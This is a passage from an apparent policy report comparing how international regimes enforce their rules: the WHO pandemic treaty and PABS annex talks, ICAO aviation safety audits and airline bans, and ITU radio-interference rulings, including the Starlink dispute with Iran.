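The Africa Group has proposed what it calls a federated model. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, explains that countries or regions would keep control of samples and data. A manufacturer would have to accept the provider's terms and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before getting access. Pakistan, speaking for its region in November 2026, answered the objection that companies could get sequences elsewhere by saying that "availability somewhere is not the same as timely,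 lawful, transparent, and traceable access". This may persuade a company that wants legal certainty, but one in a hurry might still use an openly available sequence.

Countries also disagree about when each side's duties should start. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes the talks of September 2026. It is an article for Third World Network, which generally supports the developing countries' position. Many countries, developed ones in particular, wanted governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. The European Union worried that a country might otherwise not report a virus because it posed no active risk. Other governments wanted to assess the risk first, since scientists might find a new virus in a remote animal population where it threatened nobody.

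Some developed countries also wanted access to pathogens that could cause an international emergency short of a pandemic, but would not promise products at that stage. A delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that governments could not accept a duty to share samples on those terms. A country hit by a regional epidemic would have to share its virus samples but might receive nothing until the disease had spread much further.

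Under Article 31, states can sign the Agreement only after the Assembly adopts the annex. This prevents rich countries from bringing the treaty into force while putting off the benefits, but it also means that this dispute over one article delays all the others.

A working group was due to submit the annex to the Assembly of May 2026, under the resolution that recorded the Agreement's adoption (WHO, 2025), but it missed that date. In June, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) urged governments to finish. A seventh round in July ended without a breakthrough, according to BSS's *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September* (2026). *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly all the regional groups that spoke in September pressed for binding contracts with drug companies. The EU's negotiator,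 Americo Zampetti, warned that ideological polarisation could derail the Agreement.

A ninth round of negotiations ran from 2 to 13 November. When it ended, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reported progress and a new target, the Assembly of May 2027. Even if negotiators meet that target, the Agreement will take effect only 30 days after the sixtieth ratification. WHO's earlier treaty, the tobacco convention of 2003, needed 40 ratifications and took about 18 months to get them.

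### The United States leaves

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO and end its participation in the Pandemic Agreement talks. In the order, he accused WHO of mishandling COVID-19, failing to reform and giving in to political influence from its members. He also complained that the United States paid far more than its fair share and that China contributed nearly 90 per cent less. The gap is that large only if voluntary donations are counted. The United States owed 22 per cent of compulsory dues and China about 15 per cent.

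WHO's Constitution has no withdrawal clause. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided the country paid its dues for the current year. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026 with about $260 million unpaid. WHO had no practical way to collect the money, because suspending a member's vote and services puts no pressure on one that is leaving.

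The departure did far more damage to WHO than WHO could have done to the United States. The United States had been its largest funder, providing about $1.3 billion in 2022–2023. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, and expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff. Tedros had to defend even this smaller budget at the 2025 Assembly. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, he warned the Assembly that people in at least 70 countries were missing treatment because of funding cuts. The remaining members agreed to raise their compulsory dues by 20 per cent, which replaced only part of the money.

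On 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, the United States also rejected the 2024 amendments to the Regulations. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and secretary of state Marco Rubio said the amendments would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions in response to vaguely defined risks. Kennedy also feared propaganda and censorship of the kind he believed had occurred during COVID-19. Rubio objected that the broad wording could turn emergency responses towards political aims such as solidarity.

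### Argentina and other objectors

Argentina announced its own withdrawal from WHO in February 2025. President Javier Milei's government blamed WHO for the country's long COVID-19 lockdown, accused it of lacking political independence and said Argentines would not let an international body interfere with their sovereignty or health. The previous Argentine government had imposed the lockdown, which WHO had no power to order.

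Argentina paid only about $8 million a year, so its exit cost WHO little money. The legal basis for leaving is less clear for Argentina than for the United States, because Argentina had not reserved a right to leave. When the Soviet Union and several of its allies announced their departure around 1950, WHO treated them as inactive members until they returned, but that status does not make a government attend meetings or pay dues.

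Israel and Italy also rejected the 2024 amendments. Italy had abstained on the Pandemic Agreement, saying it was defending each state's authority over public health. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, had objected to the Agreement on similar grounds.

### Could WHO order a lockdown?

Neither the amended Regulations nor the Pandemic Agreement gives WHO the power to order lockdowns, despite claims that they would. The Regulations still define WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice", and Article 22 of the Agreement explicitly rules out lockdown orders. Canada and other governments went against WHO's travel advice during the 2026 Ebola epidemic without any penalty.

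The fear had some basis in earlier proposals. In 2022 some governments suggested deleting the word "non-binding" from the Regulations and adding a promise to follow WHO's recommendations in an emergency. Negotiators dropped both ideas, but critics kept quoting them. Kennedy's worry about censorship also has some connection to the amended Regulations, which list "addressing misinformation and disinformation" among the capacities that states should build. The text does not require governments to remove anything from the internet, though a government that wanted to could cite it as justification.

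Article 22 restrains WHO's staff but does not cover the parties acting together. They can adopt amendments to the Agreement by a three-quarters vote, but an amendment binds only those that accept it. For annexes on scientific, technical or administrative matters, the parties may choose a faster procedure, under which a state is bound unless it objects within six months. An inattentive government could therefore be bound by a new technical rule. That would reduce its sovereignty, though much less than losing control over lockdowns would.

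A better objection is that a country's obligations under the Regulations can change without a vote in its legislature, because silence counts as consent. The Pandemic Agreement is less open to this criticism, because it binds only states that ratify it or otherwise join.

### A landmark or a toothless treaty

Supporters regard the Agreement as a major achievement despite its lack of sanctions. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* quotes Teodoro Herbosa, the Philippine health secretary who presided over the 2025 Assembly, calling it a "once-in-a-lifetime opportunity" to learn from COVID-19. One argument for their view is that a treaty with penalties would probably have had fewer members and might have punished poor countries for lacking money. A promised share of vaccine production would also be new for diseases other than influenza, and it would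 mean that WHO did not have to start negotiating for doses in the middle of a pandemic.

WSWS calls the treaty toothless. Sara Davies, a professor of international relations at Griffith University in Australia, similarly said that the 2024 draft ignored political realities and that WHO had no means "to make life really difficult" for countries that disregarded it, according to Local 10's *Countries struggle to draft pandemic treaty to avoid mistakes made during COVID* (2024). The adopted text's provisions on states' duties support her criticism.

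The planned contracts with manufacturers are the best answer to this criticism. A company that broke one could face a legal claim, and a company that refused to sign might lose access to samples. This could work even for a company whose government stayed outside the treaty, but it depends on the annex and on whether companies can get the same information without signing one of these contracts.

Governments could also block delivery. In 2021 India restricted vaccine exports during a severe wave of COVID-19, and the international programme supplying poorer countries lost many of the doses it had expected from an Indian manufacturer. One of the two versions of Article 12 in the June 2023 draft would have required each party with vaccine factories to help get WHO's share shipped. The adopted Article 12 has no such duty and leaves the rules on exports to the annex, so a government could still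 stop doses from leaving the country even if WHO had a valid contract for them.

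## Civil aviation: audits backed by access to airspace

Aviation safety rules carry a penalty that the outbreak rules lack. If a government supervises its airlines badly, those airlines can lose the right to fly to other countries. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets the rules, audits governments and publishes the results. It cannot ground an airline, and other governments decide whether to let the airline in.

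Their power to refuse comes from the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO and now has 193 parties. The treaty recognises each state's complete sovereignty over the airspace above its territory and requires scheduled airlines to get permission to enter. States must accept each other's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates, provided the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. A government that lets its requirements fall below those standards therefore puts its airlines' foreign routes at risk.

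### Standards and the right to differ

ICAO's Council, which consists of 40 states elected by the full membership, adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. They take effect unless a majority of all member states objects. The standards fill most of the Convention's 19 annexes, on subjects from pilot training to runway lighting.

A state that finds a standard impracticable can opt out under Article 38 of the Convention by notifying ICAO of the difference between the standard and its own practice. It doesn't need approval, but it may lose recognition abroad. For example, ICAO's standards bar pilots over 65 from international commercial flights. A state may license older pilots if it files a difference, but other states can keep those pilots out of their airspace. Over the high seas, where no state is sovereign, ICAO's rules of the air apply to everyone and no state can file a difference, so they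 are one of the few working examples of supranational rules.

Pilots and foreign regulators need to know where a country departs from ICAO's standards, but often don't. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024, found that over 60 per cent of audited states had an effective system for identifying and notifying such differences, so more than a third may lack one. A third of member states also had trouble setting up full procedures for updating their aviation laws and regulations on time when the standards changed.

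### What the auditors look for

ICAO began its present audit programme in 1999, after a rise in accidents during the late 1980s and the 1990s. Its auditors examine governments rather than airlines, checking whether a state has an adequate aviation law, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for licensing airlines and correcting faults. In 2022–2024 they used a standard list of 790 questions. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions that it answers satisfactorily.

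By the end of 2024 ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 members. The exceptions included Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen. States can delay an audit, and ICAO postponed ten visits or other checks at governments' request in those three years. But a state that signs up to the programme must answer ICAO's mandatory requests for information, and ICAO can record a failure to do so as a finding against it. WHO has no such power when a government stays silent about an outbreak.

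The most serious finding is a "significant safety concern". It means that a government is letting an airline, airport or other licence holder operate without meeting the minimum requirements, which creates an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO sends the technical details to all member states, which can take whatever action they think necessary. If the state does not deal with the problem quickly, ICAO also publishes a red flag. The flag concerns the government's supervision and does not prove that a particular airline is dangerous.

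Governments were slow to accept the publication of audit results. The heads of national aviation authorities agreed to release audit summaries in 2006 despite strong reservations that people might misread them, and publication became mandatory in March 2008, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2007). The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) noted that even then a state could post a one-page chart instead of the full report, though officials of other states could read the full version on a secure site. Anyone can now compare countries' scores in ICAO's online viewer, *Safety Audit Results*. ICAO keeps its separate audits of aviation security confidential because a list of weaknesses could help an attacker.

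### Who closes the airspace

The United States started assessing foreign regulators in 1992. Two years earlier, a Colombian airliner had run out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts a country in Category 1 if its government meets ICAO's standards for supervising airlines and in Category 2 if it does not.

After a downgrade to Category 2, a country's airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer inspection, but may not add any. An airline with no US flights can start them only by hiring aircraft and crew from an airline in good standing. US airlines must also stop selling seats on the downgraded country's flights under their own flight numbers, a practice called codesharing that brings in many connecting passengers. When the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Delta had to remove its code from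 its partner Aeromexico's flights. Mexico regained Category 1 in September 2023.

The European Union can go further and ban an airline outright. In January 2004 an Egyptian charter plane crashed into the Red Sea with 148 people aboard, most of them French. Switzerland had already barred the airline over safety, but few people in France knew. The EU responded with a common list of banned airlines, first published in March 2006. The European Commission decides which airlines to list, with advice from national experts and after giving the airline a chance to respond. It can list one airline or every airline that a government certifies. The ban applies in all EU countries.

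Both systems draw on ICAO's standards and audit findings, but neither needs a decision by ICAO. American and European officials also make their own checks and can reach different conclusions about the same country.

### Thailand from red flag to restored access

ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015. The country met only 21 of 100 criteria, according to Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand*, and the problem areas included the licensing and training of personnel. The most serious fault was that the government had certified airlines without properly checking that each could operate safely.

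Other Asian governments acted before ICAO did. In March 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding routes and charter flights, though existing scheduled services continued. Thai AirAsia X had to shelve a planned route to Sapporo, and NokScoot, a new low-cost airline, could not start flying to Tokyo. ICAO published its red flag on 18 June, after Thailand had missed the deadline to fix the problem.

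On 1 December 2015 the FAA moved Thailand to Category 2. This had little immediate effect on Thai airlines, because Thai Airways had ended its last American route, to Los Angeles, in October. The EU also reviewed Thai airlines in December and decided not to ban any.

The Thai government replaced its aviation department with a new regulator in October 2015 and brought in British advisers. The regulator then re-examined the airlines one by one. On 1 September 2017 it stopped international flights by about a dozen airlines that had not passed. ICAO removed the red flag on 6 October 2017, about 27 months after publishing it, and NokScoot began its Tokyo flights in June 2018. The FAA did not restore Category 1 until April 2025, more than nine years after the downgrade.

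The order of events suggests that Asian routes mattered more to Thailand than American ones. Within three years, Thailand fixed the fault that was blocking growth on routes to Japan and South Korea, but it took far longer to satisfy the FAA. Thailand also had advantages that many states lack: a large tourist industry to protect, money to hire foreign experts, and a military government that could reorganise a ministry by decree.

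### Whether flying became safer

Governments' audit scores have improved. Across the 159 states that ICAO had assessed under its current method, the average rose from 62.47 per cent in 2014 to 68.67 per cent in 2024. The gains were uneven:

| What the audit examines | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| Government bodies and their funding | 60.8% | 72.6% |
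| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Guidance and tools for inspectors | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| Surveillance of licence holders | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

The first five rows cover what a government sets up, such as laws and staff, and they rose by an average of 9.6 points. The last three, which cover how it uses them, rose by only 3.7. It is easier to pass a regulation than to make an airline obey it. When ICAO compared individual states' latest audits with their previous ones, 50 scores had risen, by an average of about 21 points, and 39 had fallen, by about 15.

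Better scores do not prove that fewer people die. ICAO reports far fewer fatal accidents since 1975 than it would have expected if the accident rate had stayed at its lowest level of 1975–1999 while traffic grew. But ICAO attributes part of the difference to better technology and other safety measures, and the comparison cannot separate their effects from those of the audits.

Testing the effect country by country is also difficult because fatal crashes are rare. Suppose a country's airlines make 400,000 flights a year and average one fatal accident per two million flights, or one every five years. If an audit led to reforms that halved the risk, the average would fall to one every ten years, but a researcher comparing the three years before the reforms with the three years after would probably see no difference. A more reliable study would pool many countries and account for the fact that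 regulators often act just after a bad run of accidents, when some improvement is likely anyway.

An audit can also miss serious problems. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reported that ICAO found no significant safety concern at the FAA while lawmakers and safety specialists were criticising the agency for its oversight of Boeing and a shortage of air traffic controllers.

### The ruling on flight MH17

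The Chicago Convention also makes ICAO's Council a judge of disputes between states, a role in which it has much less leverage. On 17 July 2014 a Russian-made missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people aboard. Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia in March 2022 under Article 3 *bis* of the Convention, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

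Russia contested the Council's jurisdiction and lost, then withdrew from the proceedings in the summer of 2024. On 12 May 2025 the Council found against Russia by a "significant majority" (Gwara Media, *Russia was found responsible for downing Malaysia Airlines MH17 flight in 2014*), and on 30 June it issued its reasoned decision. Pezzano (2026) points out in *Can an aggressor invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* that the Council had never before decided the merits of a dispute.

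This was a formal finding of breach, and WHO has no body that can make one. But the two governments requested a modest remedy. They wanted the Council to order Russia to negotiate with them and to facilitate the talks itself, according to The Kyiv Independent's *International Civil Aviation Organization rules Russia responsible for downing MH17*. Australia has since called on Russia to pay reparations, but the Council has no means of collecting them.

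The Convention sets two penalties for defying a final Council decision. Article 87 requires all member states to close their airspace to an airline that does not comply with the decision. That would be a powerful sanction, but it applies to airlines, and the missile case is against a state. Article 88 requires the Assembly, in which all members vote, to suspend the voting rights of a state in default. Russia could therefore lose its vote in ICAO without any new restrictions on its airlines.

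Even that penalty is on hold, because Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) on 18 September 2025, and under Article 86 an appeal suspends a decision of this kind until the Court rules. In November 2026 the Russian foreign ministry said the decision was frozen and the case had reached the merits stage, according to *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026), a report by ПРАЙМ, a Russian state news agency.

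Russia's main legal argument is based on Article 89, which preserves states' "freedom of action" in case of war. Russia contends that the Convention does not apply to armed conflict, so the Council had no authority to hear the case. According to a summary by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Russia also disputes the evidence, the attribution of the attack to Russia and the extent of the Council's powers. The Council had accepted that lawful military operations do not violate Article 3 *bis*, but did not accept that a war puts every attack on an airliner outside its authority.

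Pezzano goes further, arguing that a state which starts a war of aggression cannot use that war to escape its treaty duties. He concedes that the argument would be hard to apply to MH17, because no authoritative body has determined that Russia was already committing aggression in that part of Ukraine in 2014. The Court rejected challenges to the Council's jurisdiction in other disputes in 1972 and 2020, but it has never reviewed a Council ruling on who was responsible for shooting down an airliner.

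In a similar case, Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the Council over the Ukrainian airliner that Iranian forces shot down in January 2020. In April 2025, before the Council had decided the merits, Iran likewise appealed to the ICJ against a preliminary ruling (ICJ, 2025).

Russia says that the Council decided the MH17 case for political reasons. The Council's members are governments rather than independent judges, so the complaint would be hard to dismiss even if the ruling were correct. Many of the same governments had already turned against Russia in ICAO's elections. FlightGlobal reported that in 2022, after the full invasion of Ukraine, Russia received 80 of the 86 votes it needed for a Council seat. It failed again in 2025, with 87 of the 93 votes required, according to AVweb's *Russia ICAO Rejoin Bid Blocked*.

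In November 2026 ICAO's members filled four new Council seats, created by an amendment signed in 2016 that took almost ten years to enter into force. Ethiopia and Türkiye won 133 votes each, Oman 125 and Indonesia 110, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (2026). Russia did not stand, which Ukraine's foreign ministry welcomed, according to УНН's *Россия после двух провалов даже не решилась баллотироваться в Совет ИКАО* (2026). Without a Council seat, Russia loses influence over new standards and some prestige, but this does not affect where its airlines can fly.

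### When there is nothing left to withhold

The invasion also led states to cut off Russian airlines' access for reasons other than safety, which left less access for a safety penalty to remove. The EU closed its airspace to Russian airlines as a sanction in late February 2022 and the United States did the same in early March, while Russia closed its own to airlines from 36 countries. Russian airlines then kept hundreds of jets that belonged to foreign leasing companies, and the Russian government put many of them on its own register. Western governments called this theft, which Russia denies, according to NDTV.

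It was also a safety problem, because many of these planes no longer had valid airworthiness certificates. In April 2022 the EU put 21 Russian airlines on its safety list and the FAA moved Russia to Category 2. ICAO later issued a red flag. These measures closed no routes that the sanctions had left open, and Russian airlines kept flying to countries such as Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

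Losing access also has little effect on a state that had little to begin with. Airlines from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Liberia were on the first EU list in 2006 and still on it in 2025. Few of them could have afforded to fly to Europe, and their governments have little money for inspectors. In western and central Africa, the average score for resolving safety problems was about 36 per cent in 2024, compared with 70 per cent in Europe and the North Atlantic.

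### Why the penalty is credible

The threat is credible to a country like Thailand, which had routes to lose and the means to repair its oversight, partly because each government can restrict airlines without another's agreement. Suppose five large markets each have a 70 per cent chance of restricting a country's airlines and decide independently. If any one of them could veto a joint penalty, as in the Security Council, the chance of a penalty would be about 17 per cent (0.7⁵). If each decides for itself, the country can expect restrictions in three or four of the five.

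A government also gives up little by refusing an unsafe airline, and it protects its own passengers and people on the ground. It may also help its own airlines. While Mexico was in Category 2, American airlines could add flights between the two countries but Mexican airlines could not. This advantage makes governments more willing to act, but also gives them a motive to find fault with a competitor. A common standard and published audits limit that temptation, because other governments can see whether the evidence supports the restriction.

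The industry wants most of these standards for its own reasons. A pilot landing at an unfamiliar airport relies on runway markings and radio phrases matching those at home. Insurers and leasing companies do not want to risk money on badly maintained planes, and the airlines' trade association requires its members to pass a separate safety audit. A government that neglects the rules therefore faces pressure from its own airlines as well as from abroad. Rules that an industry would rather avoid, such as a costly limit on a profitable product, would not have this support.

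The penalty ultimately depends on a few large markets. In *Global Governance*, a book published by Microsoft on lessons for AI, the political scientist Julia Morse argues that international bodies have needed leadership from states with the expertise to write standards and the market power to enforce them, most often the United States. Blacklists in international finance also rely on market power, as would some proposals for certifying countries' AI oversight.

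Large markets can also use this power against each other. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, the second of its type to crash in five months. The two accidents killed 346 people. The FAA, which had certified the plane, at first let it keep flying. China grounded its airlines' 737 MAXs on 11 March, the EU closed its airspace to the plane on 12 March, and the United States grounded it on 13 March.

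## Radio spectrum: rulings that states can ignore

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, has a board of experts that can rule that a government has broken the radio rules. A government that ignores the board faces no penalty, whereas one that fails an aviation audit may have its airlines barred from foreign markets. Most states follow the radio rules anyway, because breaking them usually disrupts their own signals. Where governments benefit from breaking the rules, the board has spent years asking them to stop.

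Two transmitters on the same frequency in the same area can interfere with each other, and radio waves cross borders. ITU's 194 member states therefore divide up the spectrum in the Radio Regulations, which they revise every three or four years at a world conference. *WRC-19 Outcome and Challenges* (Matas, 2020) describes the Regulations as legally binding, with treaty status. The Regulations reserve each band of frequencies for particular uses, such as broadcasting or air navigation, and each government then licenses its own users.

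ITU also keeps the Master International Frequency Register. If a station might affect another country, its government enters the station's frequency there. Once ITU's staff have checked the entry against the rules, other governments must avoid interfering with the station. For most satellites, a government files its plans with ITU, negotiates with governments that filed earlier and so have priority, and has seven years to start using the frequencies.

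### Why most governments comply

If a government licenses a radio station on a frequency that its neighbour already uses near the border, listeners on both sides hear noise. The gain from breaking the rule (B in the inequality based on Fred Iklé's argument) is then negative. The government loses even if nobody detects the breach or responds to it, so the rule needs no penalty.

The register gives governments a second reason to comply. A government may use a frequency outside the rules if it causes no harmful interference, but it cannot claim protection from interference by others. Few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a satellite whose signal others could lawfully disrupt.

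States still disagree about how to divide spectrum and satellite positions. Priority for early filers favours countries that already have a space industry. After developing countries complained, conferences in the 1970s and 1980s set aside some satellite positions for every state. Governments have also filed for far more satellites than they launched. But a state that dislikes its share needs other states to respect that share.

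Italy shows how a coordination rule can fail without any hostility between states. For decades its FM stations have interfered with those of its neighbours, because Italy let them broadcast on frequencies that a 1984 regional plan had not assigned to them. Closing the stations would hurt Italian broadcasters, while much of the harm from the interference falls on listeners abroad. ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026), which covers the board's meeting in June and July 2026, records deep disappointment at Italy's lack of progress. The European Commission has also opened a case that could lead to fines against Italy. Italy responded by temporarily suspending its FM talks with France.

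### How a complaint reaches the Board

When radio users suffer interference, their government tries to trace the source and sends a report to the government responsible for the transmitter. The two governments are supposed to settle the matter by correspondence. If they cannot, either may ask for help from the Radiocommunication Bureau, ITU's permanent staff. The Bureau then writes to the other government. An unresolved case can go to the Radio Regulations Board. ITU's member states elect the Board's 12 part-time members, but the members do not represent their governments.

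The Board can request that a government act, then urge it, then strongly urge it. It can publish the case on a web page if the complaining government asks. It can also report the problem to the next world conference. ITU's constitution provides for arbitration, but this is compulsory only between states that have accepted a separate protocol.

Much of the process consists of waiting for letters. De Selding points out in *ITU board rejects US, Norwegian claims* that ITU cannot ask a member government whether it is serious, so it invites the government to "provide clarification" and later to "provide further clarification".

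### Starlink in Iran

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX, connects small dishes on the ground to thousands of satellites. Iran has never licensed it, but people have smuggled in terminals and registered them to addresses abroad, which lets them get around the government's internet controls. The Radio Regulations forbid anyone to operate a transmitter, including a Starlink terminal, without a licence from the country where it is located.

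Iran's complaint named Norway as well as the United States, because Norway had registered frequencies for Starlink with ITU. ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services* records how the case developed:

| Board meeting | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | The Board reminded Norway of its obligations and asked Iran for details |
| October 2023 | It ruled that the transmissions directly contravened the rules and asked Norway and the United States to have the terminals disabled |
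| November 2024 | It expressed "grave concern at the complete lack of progress" |
| March 2025 | It concluded that there was evidence of unauthorised transmissions and began preparing a public web page on the case |
| November 2025 | Norway was unwilling to make the operator comply without an explicit requirement in the rules |
| March 2026 | The Board found Norway in breach, but also found that it had no power to suspend Starlink's frequencies |
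| July 2026 | Neither Norway nor the United States had replied, and the Board repeated its requests |

The United States argued that an operator could not feasibly check the location of every terminal. The Board was unconvinced, because users in Iran had received a warning message in English and Persian, which suggested that the system could locate them. Starlink had also disabled more than 2,500 terminals operating illegally in another area. It switched off the terminals that Iran identified, but Iran said it could not find every terminal in such a large and mountainous country.

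Norway's legal argument is stronger. The relevant conference resolution directs the registering government to limit unlicensed use "to the extent practicable" and to cooperate in stopping it. In July 2025 the Board acknowledged that the text did not explicitly require anyone to disable terminals remotely, but said the text implied this duty where the operator was able to do so. The resolution also requires Iran to do what it can to find the terminals, and Iran had given the Board few details of its efforts. The United States maintained that the Board was exceeding its mandate.

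Iran's motives also make the case harder to judge. According to ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026), Iran's ambassador in Geneva wrote to ITU during protests in January 2026 that "terrorist groups" had used Starlink to coordinate sabotage. A government that wants Iranians to have uncensored internet access may think breaching the licensing rule is justified. But Tech Policy Press' *global fight over who governs communications satellites heats up* finds that Iran "had a point", since satellite operators need a country's approval before transmitting into it. Other governments rely on the same rule to decide which foreign companies may operate on their territory.

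The Board could do no more, so Iran turned to diplomacy. On 4 October 2026 it summoned Norway's ambassador and demanded immediate action (Xinhua, *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over Oslo's inaction on Starlink's "unauthorized" operations*, 2026). Iran has little that Norway needs and that it could threaten to withhold. The same week, Boris Vasilyev, a Russian foreign ministry official, called for ITU decisions against using Starlink to interfere in other countries' affairs, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*ITU Decisions Needed Amid Interference Via Starlink in Internal Affairs*, 2026).

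### Jamming on purpose

Most stations avoid each other's frequencies because interference would harm both, but this does not deter a government that has no use for the frequency it disrupts. Broadcasters send television programmes up to a satellite, which relays them to homes. Someone with a powerful enough dish can send the satellite a stronger signal and replace the programme with noise or another programme. Satellite navigation is even easier to disrupt, because its signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground. A jammer drowns them out, and a spoofer sends false ones that make a receiver miscalculate its position.

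Iran has been on the other side of such a dispute. In March 2010 the Board urged it to end interference from its territory with European satellites carrying the BBC's Persian television channel. Jamming from Iran continued in later years.

In 2024 Russia faced similar complaints. In March viewers of the children's channel BabyTV in Europe briefly saw Russian patriotic videos instead. By early July, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden had reported many cases of satellite interference, which the operators Eutelsat and SES traced to Russia, according to Space Intel Report's *ITU Radio Regulations Board*. The Board called on Russia to stop. ITU's agenda for the Board's July 2025 meeting shows that Sweden and Luxembourg were still asking for help with interference.

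That agenda also included a joint complaint from Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Lithuania about disruption to satellite navigation and mobile networks. Aircraft have other ways to navigate, but losing the satellite signal makes some airports hard to use. Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu, Estonia, for a month in 2024 because of the interference.

Lithuania reported in 2026 that jamming and spoofing were continuing, and that there was still interference on mobile networks near the border with Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic. Russia had not answered Lithuania's reports. At the July meeting where it also considered Starlink, the Board urged Russia to prevent any transmission that could affect navigation receivers in Lithuania, and told its staff to publish the new evidence.

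Russia also complained at that meeting, saying that transmitters in Ukraine had been deliberately disrupting television and communications channels on its Yamal 402 satellite since January 2025. The Board urged Ukraine to obey the rules on interference and asked it to investigate if the problem persisted.

Both countries are at war, and each may gain more from disrupting the other's signals than it could lose by annoying the Board. Jamming satellite navigation can also throw drones off course, which gives Russia a military reason to continue near its borders. The ITU's constitution leaves states their "entire freedom with regard to military radio installations", though these installations must avoid harmful interference as far as possible. A government can therefore describe a jammer as military equipment and dispute whether it could have avoided the interference.

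Interference does sometimes stop after a complaint. Britain reported interference with 15,295 kHz, a shortwave frequency that the BBC uses. China then monitored the frequency and found only the BBC's broadcast, and daily British checks from 26 March 2026 detected no interference. The Board thanked both governments for cooperating. The record does not show who caused the earlier interference or why it stopped, so the Board's part in ending it is uncertain.

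### When silence costs a state something

The Board does have power over the register. In July 2026 it ordered ITU's staff to delete a Chinese satellite entry called BLMIT-1. The staff had asked China for proof that a satellite was still using the frequencies and had sent two reminders, but had received no answer. Norway and the United States also failed to answer the Board over Starlink before that meeting, but they lost nothing.

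The difference lies in who has to carry out the decision:

| Case in July 2026 | Decision | Who must carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Unused Chinese satellite entry | Delete it | ITU's staff |
| Australian request for two more years to launch a satellite | Refuse it | ITU's staff |
| Starlink terminals in Iran | Urge that the operator disable them | Norway and the United States |
| Navigation jamming in Lithuania | Urge that it stop | Russia |
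| Interference with a Russian satellite | Urge compliance | Ukraine |

Australia had blamed manufacturing problems for the delay, but the Board decided that the operator had knowingly accepted the risk of an unproven design. Such a refusal matters because the satellite company may lose its priority. In November 2026 the ITU gave the company Open Cosmos more time to launch its broadband network but halved the number of satellites, according to Space Intel Report.

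Iran wanted the Board to penalize Starlink by suspending its frequencies in the register, which is a coordination tool. The Board found no rule that allowed this. Even if a rule had allowed the suspension, the satellites could have kept transmitting, and other operators would still have had to plan around thousands of them. Losing legal protection might, however, have worried Starlink's investors.

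The Board plans to report the difficulties to the 2027 world conference, which already has unauthorised satellite services on its agenda. Governments could write a clearer duty to disable terminals. A clearer duty would answer Norway's objection, but it would not by itself penalise a state that still refused.

### The Dubai conference of 2012

Governments have also resisted giving ITU a say over a new technology even when the proposed rules carried no penalty. In December 2012 they met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a separate treaty from 1988 on how telephone networks connect and charge each other. The internet had since taken over much of the telephone networks' traffic, and states disagreed about whether the treaty should cover the internet.

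When the conference ended, 89 of the 144 states entitled to sign had signed the new text, and the other 55 had refused or put off a decision. Russia, China, Brazil and many African and Arab states signed, but the United States, most of Europe, Japan and India did not.

Many of the signatories thought governments should have more influence over the internet, which private companies and technical bodies largely ran. One of those bodies, which managed the internet's address system, worked under a contract with the US government. Poorer countries also wanted clearer mobile roaming prices and help against spam, which used up their expensive bandwidth. African governments wanted recognition of a state's right of access to international telecommunications, partly because American sanctions had cut some countries off from online services. Iran called a vote on that wording, which passed 77 to 33,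 with 8 abstentions.

The United States and its allies wanted companies, engineers and users to keep their part in running the internet. They feared that articles on spam and network security would give governments an excuse to inspect and censor messages. They also objected to an attached resolution that called for all governments to have an equal role in international internet governance.

The text was mild. It excluded the content of communications, the spam article only asked states to "endeavour" to act, and the resolution was not binding. The opponents' best argument was therefore that a later conference could build on whatever this one accepted. They lost little by refusing, because the 1988 rules still applied to them.

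States were still divided in November 2026, when they met in Doha for ITU's main policy conference. Some proposals would have reopened negotiations on the treaty, and others would have ended its review, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. ITU did not explain in its closing announcement how governments had settled the question. The governments agreed to advance technical standards for AI, including standards that help different systems work together.

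## Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors

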